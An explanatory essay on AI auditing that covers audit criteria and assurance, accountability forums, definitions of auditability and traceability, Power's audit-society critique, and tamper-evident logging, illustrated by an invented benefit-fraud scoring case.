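# Auditability, Traceability and Reviewability of AI Systems: What Audits Can and Cannot Establish

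## What an audit is, and what it is for

An audit is a structured check of evidence against a stated criterion. Someone independent of the work carries it out and reports the result to a party who relies on it. Auditing developed in company accounts and public spending. Over the past decade, journalists, academics and consultants have extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that scores job applicants or predicts reoffending. Auditability is the capacity of an AI system, and of the organisation behind it, to be audited.

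AI auditing is a pressing subject in late 2026 because six large AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) points out.

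### The parts of an audit

A company applying for a bank loan draws up accounts of what it owns, what it owes and what it earned last year. The bank cannot easily check these figures itself, so it asks for an audit. The auditor checks the accounts against accounting standards, using invoices, letters from the company's banks and a count of the stock in the warehouse, then writes an opinion on whether the accounts contain any serious misstatement. This example has all the parts of an audit: an audited party (the company), an auditor, a party who relies on the result (the bank), a criterion (the accounting standards), evidence and a conclusion.

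The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes rules for accountants, requires much the same parts when accountants check things other than financial accounts. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) also allows the audited party to be one of those who rely on the report, but not the only one.

Suppose a city agency pays benefits to thousands of residents and cannot check every claim for fraud. It buys an AI model from a vendor. The model gives each claim a risk score, and staff look into the claims that score highest. One woman's claim gets a high score, and the agency stops her payments.

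An auditor could examine the agency, the vendor or both. The city council, a court or claimants in general might rely on the result. The audit could also use many different criteria. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the standard of the international organisation of national audit offices, sorts public audits by the kind of criterion they use. A financial audit of the agency would ask whether its accounts state its benefit spending correctly. A compliance audit would ask whether the fraud checks follow the law and the agency's own rules, and a performance audit whether they catch enough fraud to be worth what they cost. The agency could pass one of these audits and fail another.

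A criterion also has to be definite enough to use. IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would get similar results. "The model must be fair" is too vague to qualify. A stated limit on how much more often the agency may flag disabled claimants than others does qualify, even if people disagree with it as a definition of fairness.

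It also matters who picks the criterion. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes audits against outside standards from assessments against a firm's own goals. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against the company in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

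As a rule of thumb, the IAASB rates evidence higher if it comes from outside the audited party, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if someone wrote it down at the time. So an auditor of the benefit agency should prefer watching the model score a batch of claims to hearing the vendor describe how it scores them.

Audits "can never provide absolute assurance", in INTOSAI's words, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They can offer either reasonable or limited assurance, and a press release can easily obscure the difference. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion that the agency complied in all material respects. Limited assurance means only that the auditor did less work and found nothing to suggest that the agency had not complied.

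An audit's conclusions also go out of date. An opinion about a process covers only the period the auditor examined. This problem is worse for AI because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, warns that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

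### Answering to somebody

People usually want audits for the sake of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a much narrower meaning, which AI researchers have since taken up. In this sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

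A minister before parliament fits the definition, and so does a doctor before a disciplinary tribunal. An agency that only publishes its model's code does not, because publication doesn't oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise the code, or oblige the agency to answer questions about it. Bovens's definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. He counts fines, forced resignations, and even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

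*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies this to AI through four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the benefit case, even the first question is hard to answer, because the vendor built the model, a manager bought it, and a caseworker stopped the payments, perhaps without knowing how the score was produced. Bovens and others call this the problem of many hands.

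A recent exchange in the UK Parliament shows how a forum can question a department and still lack the evidence to check its answer. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, with the outcomes and the rates by protected characteristic (traits covered by discrimination law, such as age, sex or race). The department's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates. Because of the word "directly", the answer could be true even if a model ranks claims for a member of staff, who then refers them. The answer does not settle whether the department has such a model, and the department gave the MP no evidence to support it.

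An audit can supply that evidence. In June 2026 the UK's National Audit Office reported on a case much like the invented one, a crackdown by HMRC, the tax authority, on child benefit fraud. HMRC had acted on data wrongly showing that families had left the country. It was short of experienced staff and had also dropped a check against payroll tax records. About 23,000 families wrongly lost their benefit, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

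Auditors usually don't control what happens after an audit. Bovens counts audit offices among the forums because they question and judge officials, but he notes that most can only expose waste and suggest improvements. Parliament then has to put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

Without that chain, even a severe audit may change little. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, and Facebook faced no forum, in Bovens's terms, with the power to make it adopt the rest. The German Marshall Fund paper credits the auditors with independence but questions whether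 an audit has succeeded if its most concrete result is a vague promise.

### Who audits, and what they may look at

An organisation's staff can carry out an internal audit, also called a first-party audit, of work they did not do themselves. Internal audits tend to have the best access and get the least publicity. One exception made headlines in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the field, gives this example.

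An external audit uses auditors from outside the organisation. If the organisation hires them, the audit is second-party. For example, pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, hired two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, who read its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. In a third-party audit, the auditors have no contract with the organisation. The best-known example is the news organisation ProPublica's audit of a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

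Even specialists use these labels differently. (The "third party" is unrelated to the three roles of audited party, auditor and reader.) When pymetrics marketed its study as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that its employees had co-written it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" only for hired auditors. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to audited companies paying their auditors, but they still call independent auditors paid this way "third-party". Under the definitions given here, the auditors that the AI companies have promised to hire by the end of December will be second-party.

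Auditors also differ in what they may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access, three of which matter most:

- With **black-box access** the auditor can send inputs to the system and see the outputs, and nothing else.
- With **white-box access** the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input).
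- With **outside-the-box access** the auditor can see information around the model: training data, source code, documents, the results of the developer's own tests.

Grey-box access means a partial view of the internals. Outside-the-box access is separate from how much of the internals an auditor can see, since an auditor may have either the training documents or the weights without the other. In the benefit case, the vendor may well hold both. The agency can then let an auditor send made-up claims through the model and read the agency's own case files, but it cannot provide the weights or training documents because it never received them.

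### Before and after what?

Writers on audits use the terms *ex ante* (before) and *ex post* (after), often without saying before or after which event. Suppose the vendor finishes the model in January, the agency puts it to use in June, and the claimant loses her payments in September. An audit in April is *ex post* with respect to design but *ex ante* with respect to release and harm. An audit in October comes after the claimant's loss but before any harm to the next claimant. Calling either one just "an *ex post* audit" leaves out which event it follows.

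Cen and Alur make a related distinction between retrospective audits, which examine how a system has behaved, and prospective audits, which include tests on situations that have not yet arisen. An auditor can therefore conduct a prospective audit even of a system that has been running for years.

Accountability is mostly retrospective. Forums may watch actors while they act, but *An Interactionist View of Accountability* says that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the conduct in question. Bovens agrees, but adds that officials who expect awkward questions adjust their plans beforehand, so a forum that judges only past conduct can still affect what happens next.

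### Tests, impact assessments and investigations

A test produces a measurement. For example, someone runs 10,000 old claims through the agency's model and finds that it flags 9 per cent of claims from one district and 4 per cent from another. This measurement becomes an audit finding only when an auditor compares it with a criterion and reports the result to somebody who relies on it. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, evaluation measures or analyses properties of a system or organisation, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and an audit is a systematic kind of assessment that may use both.

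An impact assessment is a forecast, normally written by the organisation that wants to deploy a system, of what might go wrong and what the organisation will do about it. Canadian federal bodies, for example, answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur list this among legal requirements for audits, and laws and policies often use "audit" to mean a self-assessment. The distinction still matters because nobody independent has to check the answers in an impact assessment. An auditor could later compare the forecast with what happened to the people affected.

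An investigation, unlike an audit, starts with an event or a suspicion. The investigator might ask why a particular woman lost her money and who decided it. They may have no criterion at the outset and follow the evidence. INTOSAI leaves audit offices free to investigate but treats this work as outside its audit standards. In practice, one often leads to the other. For example, an auditor finds a batch of unexplained stoppages, and someone then has to find out what happened.

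### Questions about one stopped claim

The claimant wants to know why the model picked her claim. A charity that advises people like her wants to know whether the model treats some groups differently from others. Her lawyer asks whether the process was lawful, a question that covers the caseworker and the letter she received as well as the software. Councillors who approved the purchase want to know how the vendor built the model and whose data it used. Eventually someone asks whether the agency could have prevented the harm.

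Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Comparing groups requires the scores of many claims, and the comparison may be reassuring even if the decision about this woman was indefensible. Her file might show who stopped the payments and on what grounds, but not how the vendor chose its training data. The vendor may be the only one who knows that, and its contract with the city may not require it to disclose this. Whether the agency could have prevented the harm depends on what its staff knew, or could have found out, before they stopped the payments. An auditor who arrives in October has to work that out largely from whatever records were kept in June.

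## Auditability: the capacity to be checked

What an audit in October can find depends largely on whether the agency and the vendor kept such records and whether an auditor may see them. Writers who define auditability agree that it is a capacity to be checked. That capacity depends on the check, because an auditor may be able to carry out one check but not another on the same model in the same organisation. Some writers attribute the capacity to the model and others to the model and the organisation together, but neither answer is quite right because both leave out the check.

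### The main definitions

In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues told developers to enable "interested third parties to probe, understand, and review the behavior of the algorithm". Their principles are commonly called the FAT/ML principles, for fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. On this definition, outsiders check the algorithm's behaviour, and they need no official role to do so. Under the principles, developers should provide detailed documentation, sample data where an audit requires it, an API (which lets outside software query the system), and terms of service that allow researchers to run automated audits.

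Terms of service are an unusual item on this list because they are not part of the algorithm. If the vendor of the fraud model deletes a clause that forbids automated queries, the model becomes more auditable without itself changing, because researchers can now test it with automated queries without breaking the terms.

The FAT/ML principles also allow for limits on access. Sensitive information may mean that only a designated third party can do the audit, and developers have to consider how to give auditors access without opening the system to manipulation. With the fraud model, for example, a fraudster could use the same API to learn which false claims get low scores. The principles do not supply a criterion to audit against, and without one outsiders can monitor and criticise a system but cannot audit it.

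The European Union's definition covers more of the system, adding data and design processes, but leaves out the system's behaviour and the auditor. The glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), as the IT Law Wiki quotes it, defines auditability as an AI system's ability to undergo an assessment of its "algorithms, data and design processes".

The wording attributes the ability to the AI system, but people carry out the design processes, often before the system exists. If the vendor's engineers chose the training data in a meeting and took no notes, no feature of the finished model will let an auditor assess that choice. The expert group partly acknowledged this when it added that developers can help by ensuring traceability and logging from the early design phase. It also noted that auditability need not mean publishing business models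 or intellectual property, so a confidential audit would qualify.

A year later, the same group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) kept this definition almost word for word and added two questions for developers that go beyond it. The first is whether they have set up mechanisms that facilitate auditability, such as traceability of the development process and logging of the system's outcomes and its good and bad effects. The second is whether they have ensured that independent third parties can audit the system. Both questions are about the organisation's conduct, and the definition does not mention outcomes or effects.

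The group's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination of "some required properties" of a company, a product or a piece of software. A system can therefore be auditable only with respect to some required properties, but the group's definition of auditability does not mention them.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes used to develop, test, deploy and maintain it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. This capacity depends on procedural, technical and organisational conditions, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper also treats reviewability as part of auditability, meaning that the whole decision process is recorded so that others can judge it.

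This is the fullest of the AI definitions, though an older one from outside AI is arguably neater. The IT Law Wiki quotes guidelines for cloud computing contracts that define auditability as the ability to support an independent, documented process for obtaining "audit evidence" and deciding how far "audit criteria" are fulfilled. This definition covers evidence and criteria in one sentence, and it would apply outside computing as well as to AI.

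### Auditable for what, and by whom?

Even Verma and colleagues seem inconsistent when they use the word without saying what the audit is for. They describe ProPublica's work on the reoffending score COMPAS as an audit that revealed racial bias, with a false alarm rate roughly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. But the same chapter calls COMPAS a case of "auditability gone wrong" and says that the public debate raged because the algorithm "was not auditable", which makes it hard to see how ProPublica could have audited it.

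Outsiders could audit COMPAS against some criteria but not others. Checking for unequal error rates required only scores and outcomes, which they had. But they could not check how COMPAS turned a defendant's answers into a score, because the company kept the formula and the weighting of factors secret.

On this relational reading, calling a system "auditable" requires specifying the criterion and the auditor. A system, together with the organisation behind it, is auditable against that criterion if the auditor's access would yield enough evidence to reach a conclusion. How much evidence is enough depends on the level of assurance the reader wants, since the same evidence may support limited assurance but not reasonable assurance.

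The benefit agency's model shows how far the answer can vary for a single system:

| Criterion | Evidence the auditor needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags disabled claimants at most 1.2 times as often as others | Scores for many claims, with claimants' disability status | The agency |
| A caseworker read the file before stopping a payment | Case notes, and the times at which staff opened files | The agency |
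| The model in use in June is the one the agency tested in April | Version records for both dates | The vendor, perhaps the agency |
| The vendor had the right to use its training data | Contracts and a list of data sources | The vendor |

An auditor working for the agency could start checking the disability and case-file criteria immediately. To check the training data, the auditor would need the vendor's cooperation, which the agency could have secured by writing a right of access into the contract. The charity that advises claimants cannot check any of the four unless the agency, the vendor or a court lets it see the evidence.

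Auditability, like solubility, depends partly on something outside the thing described. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, yet people call it "soluble" without naming the liquid because everyone assumes water. Accountants can likewise call accounts "auditable" because everyone assumes the accounting standards, a qualified auditor and the usual invoices and bank letters. AI has no such default. Verma and colleagues list missing metrics, missing certification schemes and audit frameworks that do not agree on scope or method. They cite an interview study of 35 auditors, which found that many tools were available but that they gave too little support for holding anyone accountable.

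A purely relational notion of auditability still gives developers something to aim at. They have to build a system long before they know who will audit it or against what criteria, but they can prepare for likely audits. Records of training data, model versions and individual decisions are useful for a wide range of criteria, and a developer who keeps them and can show them to outsiders can fairly call the system "highly auditable". The phrase is then shorthand for a list of checks and a list of people who could carry them out, and a buyer can ask for both lists.

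Without such lists, the claim that a system is auditable means almost nothing, because every system is auditable for something. For example, anyone can check whether a vendor's website gives the model the same name on every page. When the expert group published the pilot version of its assessment list in 2019, it warned that compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance", as quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*.

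### Neither transparency nor explanation

Verma and colleagues distinguish "auditable" from "transparent" and "explainable", though people often use the three terms interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Explainability means making the system's workings and decisions understandable to people. They write that a system may be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable".

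*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, distinguishes information that operators "push" from information that others "pull". Under transparency, the operator pushes out information to nobody in particular. An explanation is partly push and partly pull, because someone may ask for it but the operator selects its contents, and may choose too narrowly or leave out what is awkward. Williams and colleagues place both auditability and reviewability at the pull end, where the person checking decides what to look at.

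These differences matter most when a system has some of these properties but not others. Suppose the fraud model is a large neural network. Nobody can say in plain words why it gave the woman's claim a high score, and the vendor treats its design as a trade secret. But the vendor has kept the training data and every version of the model, and the agency has logged every claim, score, staff action and outcome. Both open these records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The model is neither transparent to the public nor explainable to the claimant, but the auditor can still establish how often it flagged honest claimants in each group, whether the vendor introduced a new version in August, and how many payments the agency stopped before anyone had opened the file.

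Opacity does limit what an auditor can establish. If the criterion is that no score may depend on nationality, even indirectly through a claimant's postcode, complete logs might reveal a suspicious pattern without showing what caused it. Verma and colleagues allow for this when they call transparency and explainability "critical contributory factors" in effective auditability. How much these factors contribute depends on the criterion. They help a great deal with this one, but very little with checking whether the vendor changed versions.

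Now suppose that the agency uses a points table, published on its website, instead of a neural network. The table gives three points for a recent change of address, two for self-employment, and so on, and the agency checks anyone who reaches eight. A claimant can work out her own score on paper. But the official who drew up the table has retired, and nobody recorded which past cases the points came from, or whether the table was meant to catch only deliberate fraud or honest mistakes as well. An auditor can recalculate scores and test the table on old claims, but cannot establish whether the official drew on a fair sample of cases or whether the agency still uses the table for its original purpose.

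More openness would not help the agency here, because it has nothing left to disclose. The points table is arguably still not transparent by Verma and colleagues' definition, which includes data and design. Williams and colleagues quote a related warning from Kroll and others that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

A model with open weights and undisclosed training data is another mixed case. Anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and inspect its activations, so an auditor has white-box access without asking permission. Suppose the developer says it removed all medical records before training. The weights contain no list of the training documents, and the auditor has no training data to compare with the claim. Verma and colleagues identify lack of access to training data as a particular obstacle to auditing large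 language models. They have mainly proprietary models in mind, but open weights do not remove the obstacle when the audit criterion concerns data. Unlike the agency with its points table, though, this developer probably still has the evidence, and could make the model auditable on this point by letting one outsider examine that evidence.

Accountability differs from all of these because it needs a forum. The agency could keep perfect logs for ten years and never face anyone entitled to ask for them. Conversely, the Department for Work and Pensions answered to Parliament about its fraud models but gave the MP nothing to check its answer against. Still, Williams and colleagues argue that duties to be transparent or reviewable have little practical effect unless somebody can hold an organisation to account for failing to meet them. Few organisations will pay for records that no one can demand.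 Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as slow and optional.

### Power's argument: making things auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued since the 1990s that organisations change themselves to become more auditable, and not always for the better. He wrote about British public services. According to LSE's summary of his findings, governments were moving from direct control to regulators and self-control inside organisations. His argument has four premises.

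Auditors cannot observe most of the things people care about, such as good teaching or a fair decision. They work from what Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, calls primary traces, for example a tick in a box, an attendance certificate or a satisfaction score. Each trace is a simplified stand-in for the work, and staff collect traces and add them up to produce an account of the whole organisation.

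Next, people have to agree on which traces will count as evidence. In "Making Things Auditable" (1996), as quoted by Verma and colleagues, Power called an audit "an active process of making things auditable". By their account, this involves negotiating a body of knowledge that institutions will accept and creating an environment receptive to it. For example, the parties have to come to accept a student questionnaire as evidence of good teaching, since nothing about good teaching dictates that it be measured that way.

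The third premise is that organisations then reshape themselves to produce the accepted evidence. They set up control systems and reporting lines so that others can inspect them. According to LSE's summary, Power found that organisations were adopting quantitative performance measures to become "auditable" and "inspectable".

Finally, the record can replace what it was supposed to represent. Power (2019) models this as a habit. The more often people produce an audit trail, the more they treat its figures as the facts of performance, and the more willing they are to extend it to new areas, even when they can see that it distorts their work. His example is a diversity officer whose only evidence of compliance might be certificates from an annual half-day training session.

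If all four premises hold, a clean audit may show little more than that an organisation has learned to produce documents that auditors can check. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power concluded that audits impose their own values and often have "unintended and dysfunctional consequences" for the audited organisation.

Suppose the council wants a person at the benefit agency to review every flagged claim before payments stop. The auditors and the agency agree to accept a ticked box marked "reviewed" as evidence. The agency makes the box compulsory, so the software will not stop a payment without it, and the next audit finds that staff reviewed 100 per cent of cases. But caseworkers with forty claims to clear by lunchtime have learned to tick the box and move on. In relational terms, the agency has become perfectly auditable against the criterion "someone ticked the box", but everyone reads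 the result as if the criterion were "someone considered the evidence".

How often this happens is unknown. The first two premises are true of any audit, and the third is often harmless, since a firm that starts keeping its invoices has also reshaped itself for auditors. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth, which is only a claim about what can happen. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power lists three weaknesses that critics found in the book: it concentrated on the UK, it had no theory of the mechanism, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable". The last criticism is that he picked cases because auditing had gone wrong in them, and such cases cannot show how common the problem is. Power answers the critics with his model of the audit trail, which proposes a mechanism, but he describes its propositions as hypotheses for others to test.

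### Telling a useful record from a ritual one

A more basic reply to Power is that every check needs agreed evidence. The auditor of the company that wanted a bank loan could not verify its stock without accepting a warehouse count as evidence of what was there. If the parties had not agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence, the company could dispute every finding. Negotiating a standard of evidence does not make it a bad one, and the agency's auditors could have negotiated for something better than a tick.

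Power has since moved some way towards this view. In the 2019 article he argues that translating a value such as transparency into routines and records is "risky" for the value, but that without this translation it will never influence an organisation. Student satisfaction scores, for example, are crude but can make a university pay attention to how students experience it. His other example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company reporting passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Companies and their advisers responded with far more paperwork than the law required, much of it box-checking. Yet over time, he says, the law did make internal controls publicly visible.

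The remaining practical problem is telling the two kinds of record apart. Power's best example of a useful record is the checklist that airline pilots go through before take-off. Ticking an item is part of checking the aircraft and also leaves a trace for an auditor. Pilots normally design these lists themselves, and would want them even if nobody audited them. Power contrasts this with demands that have little to do with how people already work, which may lead them to create the required traces without doing the work behind them.

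An auditor can ask whether the people who make a record also use it. If a caseworker writes two lines on why a claim looks wrong because a colleague will need them when the claimant calls, those lines are better evidence than a compulsory tick. The length of a file is a poor guide to how carefully decisions were made. Power expects people who fear blame to make their records longer and more precise than anyone requires, so an agency whose staff fear blame could easily have the thickest files and the most careless decisions.

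An auditor can also check whether the record varies with how the work is done. If every box on every claim is ticked, the auditor cannot tell from the ticks whether a claim was reviewed carefully or not at all. The auditor could compare the ticks with something the caseworkers do not control, such as how many stopped payments a tribunal later restored. With the agency's consent, the auditor could also slip in invented files containing an obvious mistake, such as a claim the model flagged because two people share a name, and count how many the caseworkers let through.

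Automatic logging removes part of the problem, because software can record each score and the time of each decision without relying on anyone's memory. The logs do not show whether a caseworker thought about the score. The agency could look for evidence of this by recording how long each caseworker keeps a file open, but it would then be monitoring its employees minute by minute. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) sees the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blurring in this way, and thinks his thesis may need adjusting as a result. Timing could also become a ritual, since caseworkers who know about it can leave a file open without reading it.

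## Traceability: linking behaviour to its origins

Even reliable data on how long caseworkers keep a file open would not explain why the model gave the woman's claim a high score. To explain the score, an auditor has to trace it to the version of the model that produced it, the data behind that version, and the people who chose both. Traceability is the ability to make those links. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, defines it broadly as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does.

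The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which Kroll (2020) recounts in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, involves all three parts: how the system worked, what it was for, and how it came to be built that way. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software routine crashed when it tried to put a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup computer failed first, then the main one, which was running the same code. The guidance software steered on bad data until the boosters tore off and the rocket destroyed itself. The routine's purpose was to keep the rocket balanced on the ground. It had no job after lift-off, but engineers had left it running in case of a short delay to the launch. The inquiry board found that nobody had fully understood the consequences of that decision, and it spread the responsibility across programmers, designers, test engineers and managers.

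A crash log would have shown which number did not fit, but not that the routine had no reason to be running.

### Requirements, tools and gaps

Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability". He derived software requirements from them, matched these to the tools engineers already have, and identified gaps between the requirements and the tools.

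Policy documents can define traceability requirements very broadly. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability to development and testing, operation, the behaviour of users, and auditing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, is more concrete. Developers must have a system for logging inputs and outputs, document what it covers, and justify any logging that is not detailed enough to reproduce results. For models that can give different outputs for the same input, developers also store the model's intermediate values where these are needed to reproduce or trace results. They can then check whether saving the random seed, the starting number from which a program derives its "random" choices, would have been enough.

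Engineers have tools for much of this. Version control keeps past states of the code, and experiment trackers record the data, settings and results of each training run. But *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these tools serve developers and often don't record who approved a change, on what conditions and why. That is a large gap if traceability includes purpose.

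Developers also write model cards, short documents that describe a finished model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared these cards with ethics guidelines. The guidelines require a complete account of where the data came from and how the developers built the model, whereas the cards gave basic version numbers and modification dates. Handwritten documents also go out of date as the data, code and settings change, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review.

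Even an accurate card describes only one model or dataset, but tracing depends on the connections between models and datasets. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that companies often compress or convert a model before running it but keep the original name. An auditor who looks up that name finds documents for the original model rather than the version in use.

### Narrower definitions and the EU's logging duty

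Engineering standards define traceability more modestly. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard on software processes, defines it as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between items, especially where one precedes another (quoted in Azarang, 2026, *From Traceability to Justifiability*). For the fraud model, this would mean linking the requirement "flag no more than 500 claims a week" to the code that enforces the limit and the test that checks it.

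The US standards body NIST starts from actions instead. Its security control SA-8(22), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, requires that security-relevant actions be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they are taken, and that a trustworthy infrastructure record the details. In the benefit agency, such tracing would identify the account that changed the model's settings and the person or team behind it.

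An agency could meet both definitions without recording why it wanted the change. A technical report on configuration management, which Azarang also quotes, comes closer to Kroll by defining traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The Ariane routine would have had poor traceability under this definition.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended and within its obligations, according to Ojewale and colleagues' summary. The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National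 Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Until then, whether such logs exist depends on contracts, other laws and each provider's own practices.

Automatic logs cover only what a system does while it runs, so a full trace needs other records as well.

### What a full trace holds

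A trace also has to cross the boundaries between organisations. The term for this is decision provenance, which Singh, Cobbe and Norval introduced. As Bekavac and Mayer (2026) summarise it, accountability requires following the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its knock-on effects through every connected component, whoever owns it. Inspecting the model alone is too narrow. Combined with the records that Ojewale and colleagues recommend at each stage, this gives a list along the following lines:

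- **Purpose:** who asked for the system, for which uses, who approved it, and any exceptions they granted.
- **Data:** sources, permissions, filtering, and the exact version of the dataset used in training.
- **Training:** the code and settings of each run, and the model version that came out of it.
- **Testing:** which version the testers examined, on what cases, and which weaknesses they knew about when they signed it off.
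- **Operation:** the version and settings in use at every moment, with the author and date of each change.
- **Decisions:** the inputs, output and time of each case, any random seed, and what staff did next.
- **Effects:** where the result went, such as another department that relies on the same fraud flag.

With all of this, an auditor could reconstruct the stopped payment by working backwards from the letter the claimant received on 9 September.

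The case log shows that a caseworker stopped her payments that morning. Her claim had scored 83, and the agency's software put every claim scoring 80 or more in the caseworkers' queue. The settings history shows that the cut-off had been 90 until 20 August, when a manager lowered it because the fraud team had time to spare. The stored inputs include two changes of address within a year, but one of these was a clerk correcting her flat number and only the other was a real move. When the auditor reruns the claim with a single change of address, the score falls to 64.

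The score came from version 1.3 of the model. The agency had tested version 1.2 in April, but the vendor replaced it in August. Version 1.2 gives the same claim a score of 71. The vendor's training records show that version 1.3 was trained on an extra batch of cases from another city, which had labelled a claim "fraud" whenever it stopped the payments, whether or not anyone later proved fraud. The purchase file shows that the council approved the model for choosing claims to check, but did not approve stopping payments before the check was complete.

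So the old cut-off, the old version or a correct address record would have been enough to keep the claim out of the queue. The trace shows that the manager, the vendor and the clerk each contributed to the outcome, but it doesn't establish how much blame each deserves. It was also possible only because somebody had kept version 1.2 in working order. Otherwise, the auditor would know that the model had changed but could only guess whether the change mattered.

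### When the audited party writes the log

Every record in that reconstruction came from the agency or its vendor. The manager could edit the settings history so that the cut-off appears to have been 80 since June. The vendor could relabel its files so that version 1.3 appears to be the one the agency tested. An auditor who arrives in October may be unable to detect either change.

Ordinary software can help detect changes to a log. A program can compute a fingerprint, or hash, of each entry: a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, an altered entry will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. The owner of the log could still recompute all the later fingerprints, so someone outside the owner's control has to hold a recent one for comparison. Even then, this method cannot reveal entries that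 were false from the start or events that were never logged.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a stronger requirement that the public be able to verify that an agency applied a rule it had fixed in advance, even if the rule and the personal data stay secret. Secrecy can be legitimate because fraudsters could exploit a published rule. The method has four steps.

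1. **Commit to the rule.** Before it sees any claims, the agency feeds its rule, in the form of source code, into a program together with a random secret key. The program returns a short string called a cryptographic commitment, which the agency publishes in a newspaper or official gazette. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, and the agency cannot later find a different rule that fits it.
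2. **Decide, and commit to each case.** For every claim, the agency also publishes a commitment to the inputs it used and another to the result.
3. **Prove that the three belong together.** The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it.
4. **Open the envelopes if someone objects.** A court can order the agency to hand over the rule, the inputs and the keys, and can check them against the published commitments.

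Let *R* be the rule, *x* the inputs and *y* the result, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be the commitments to them. The agency proves that it knows an *R*, an *x* and a *y* that open *A*, *B* and *C*, and that *R*(*x*) = *y*. The public sees only *A*, *B*, *C* and the proof. If *A* is the same for every claim, the agency used the same rule each time.

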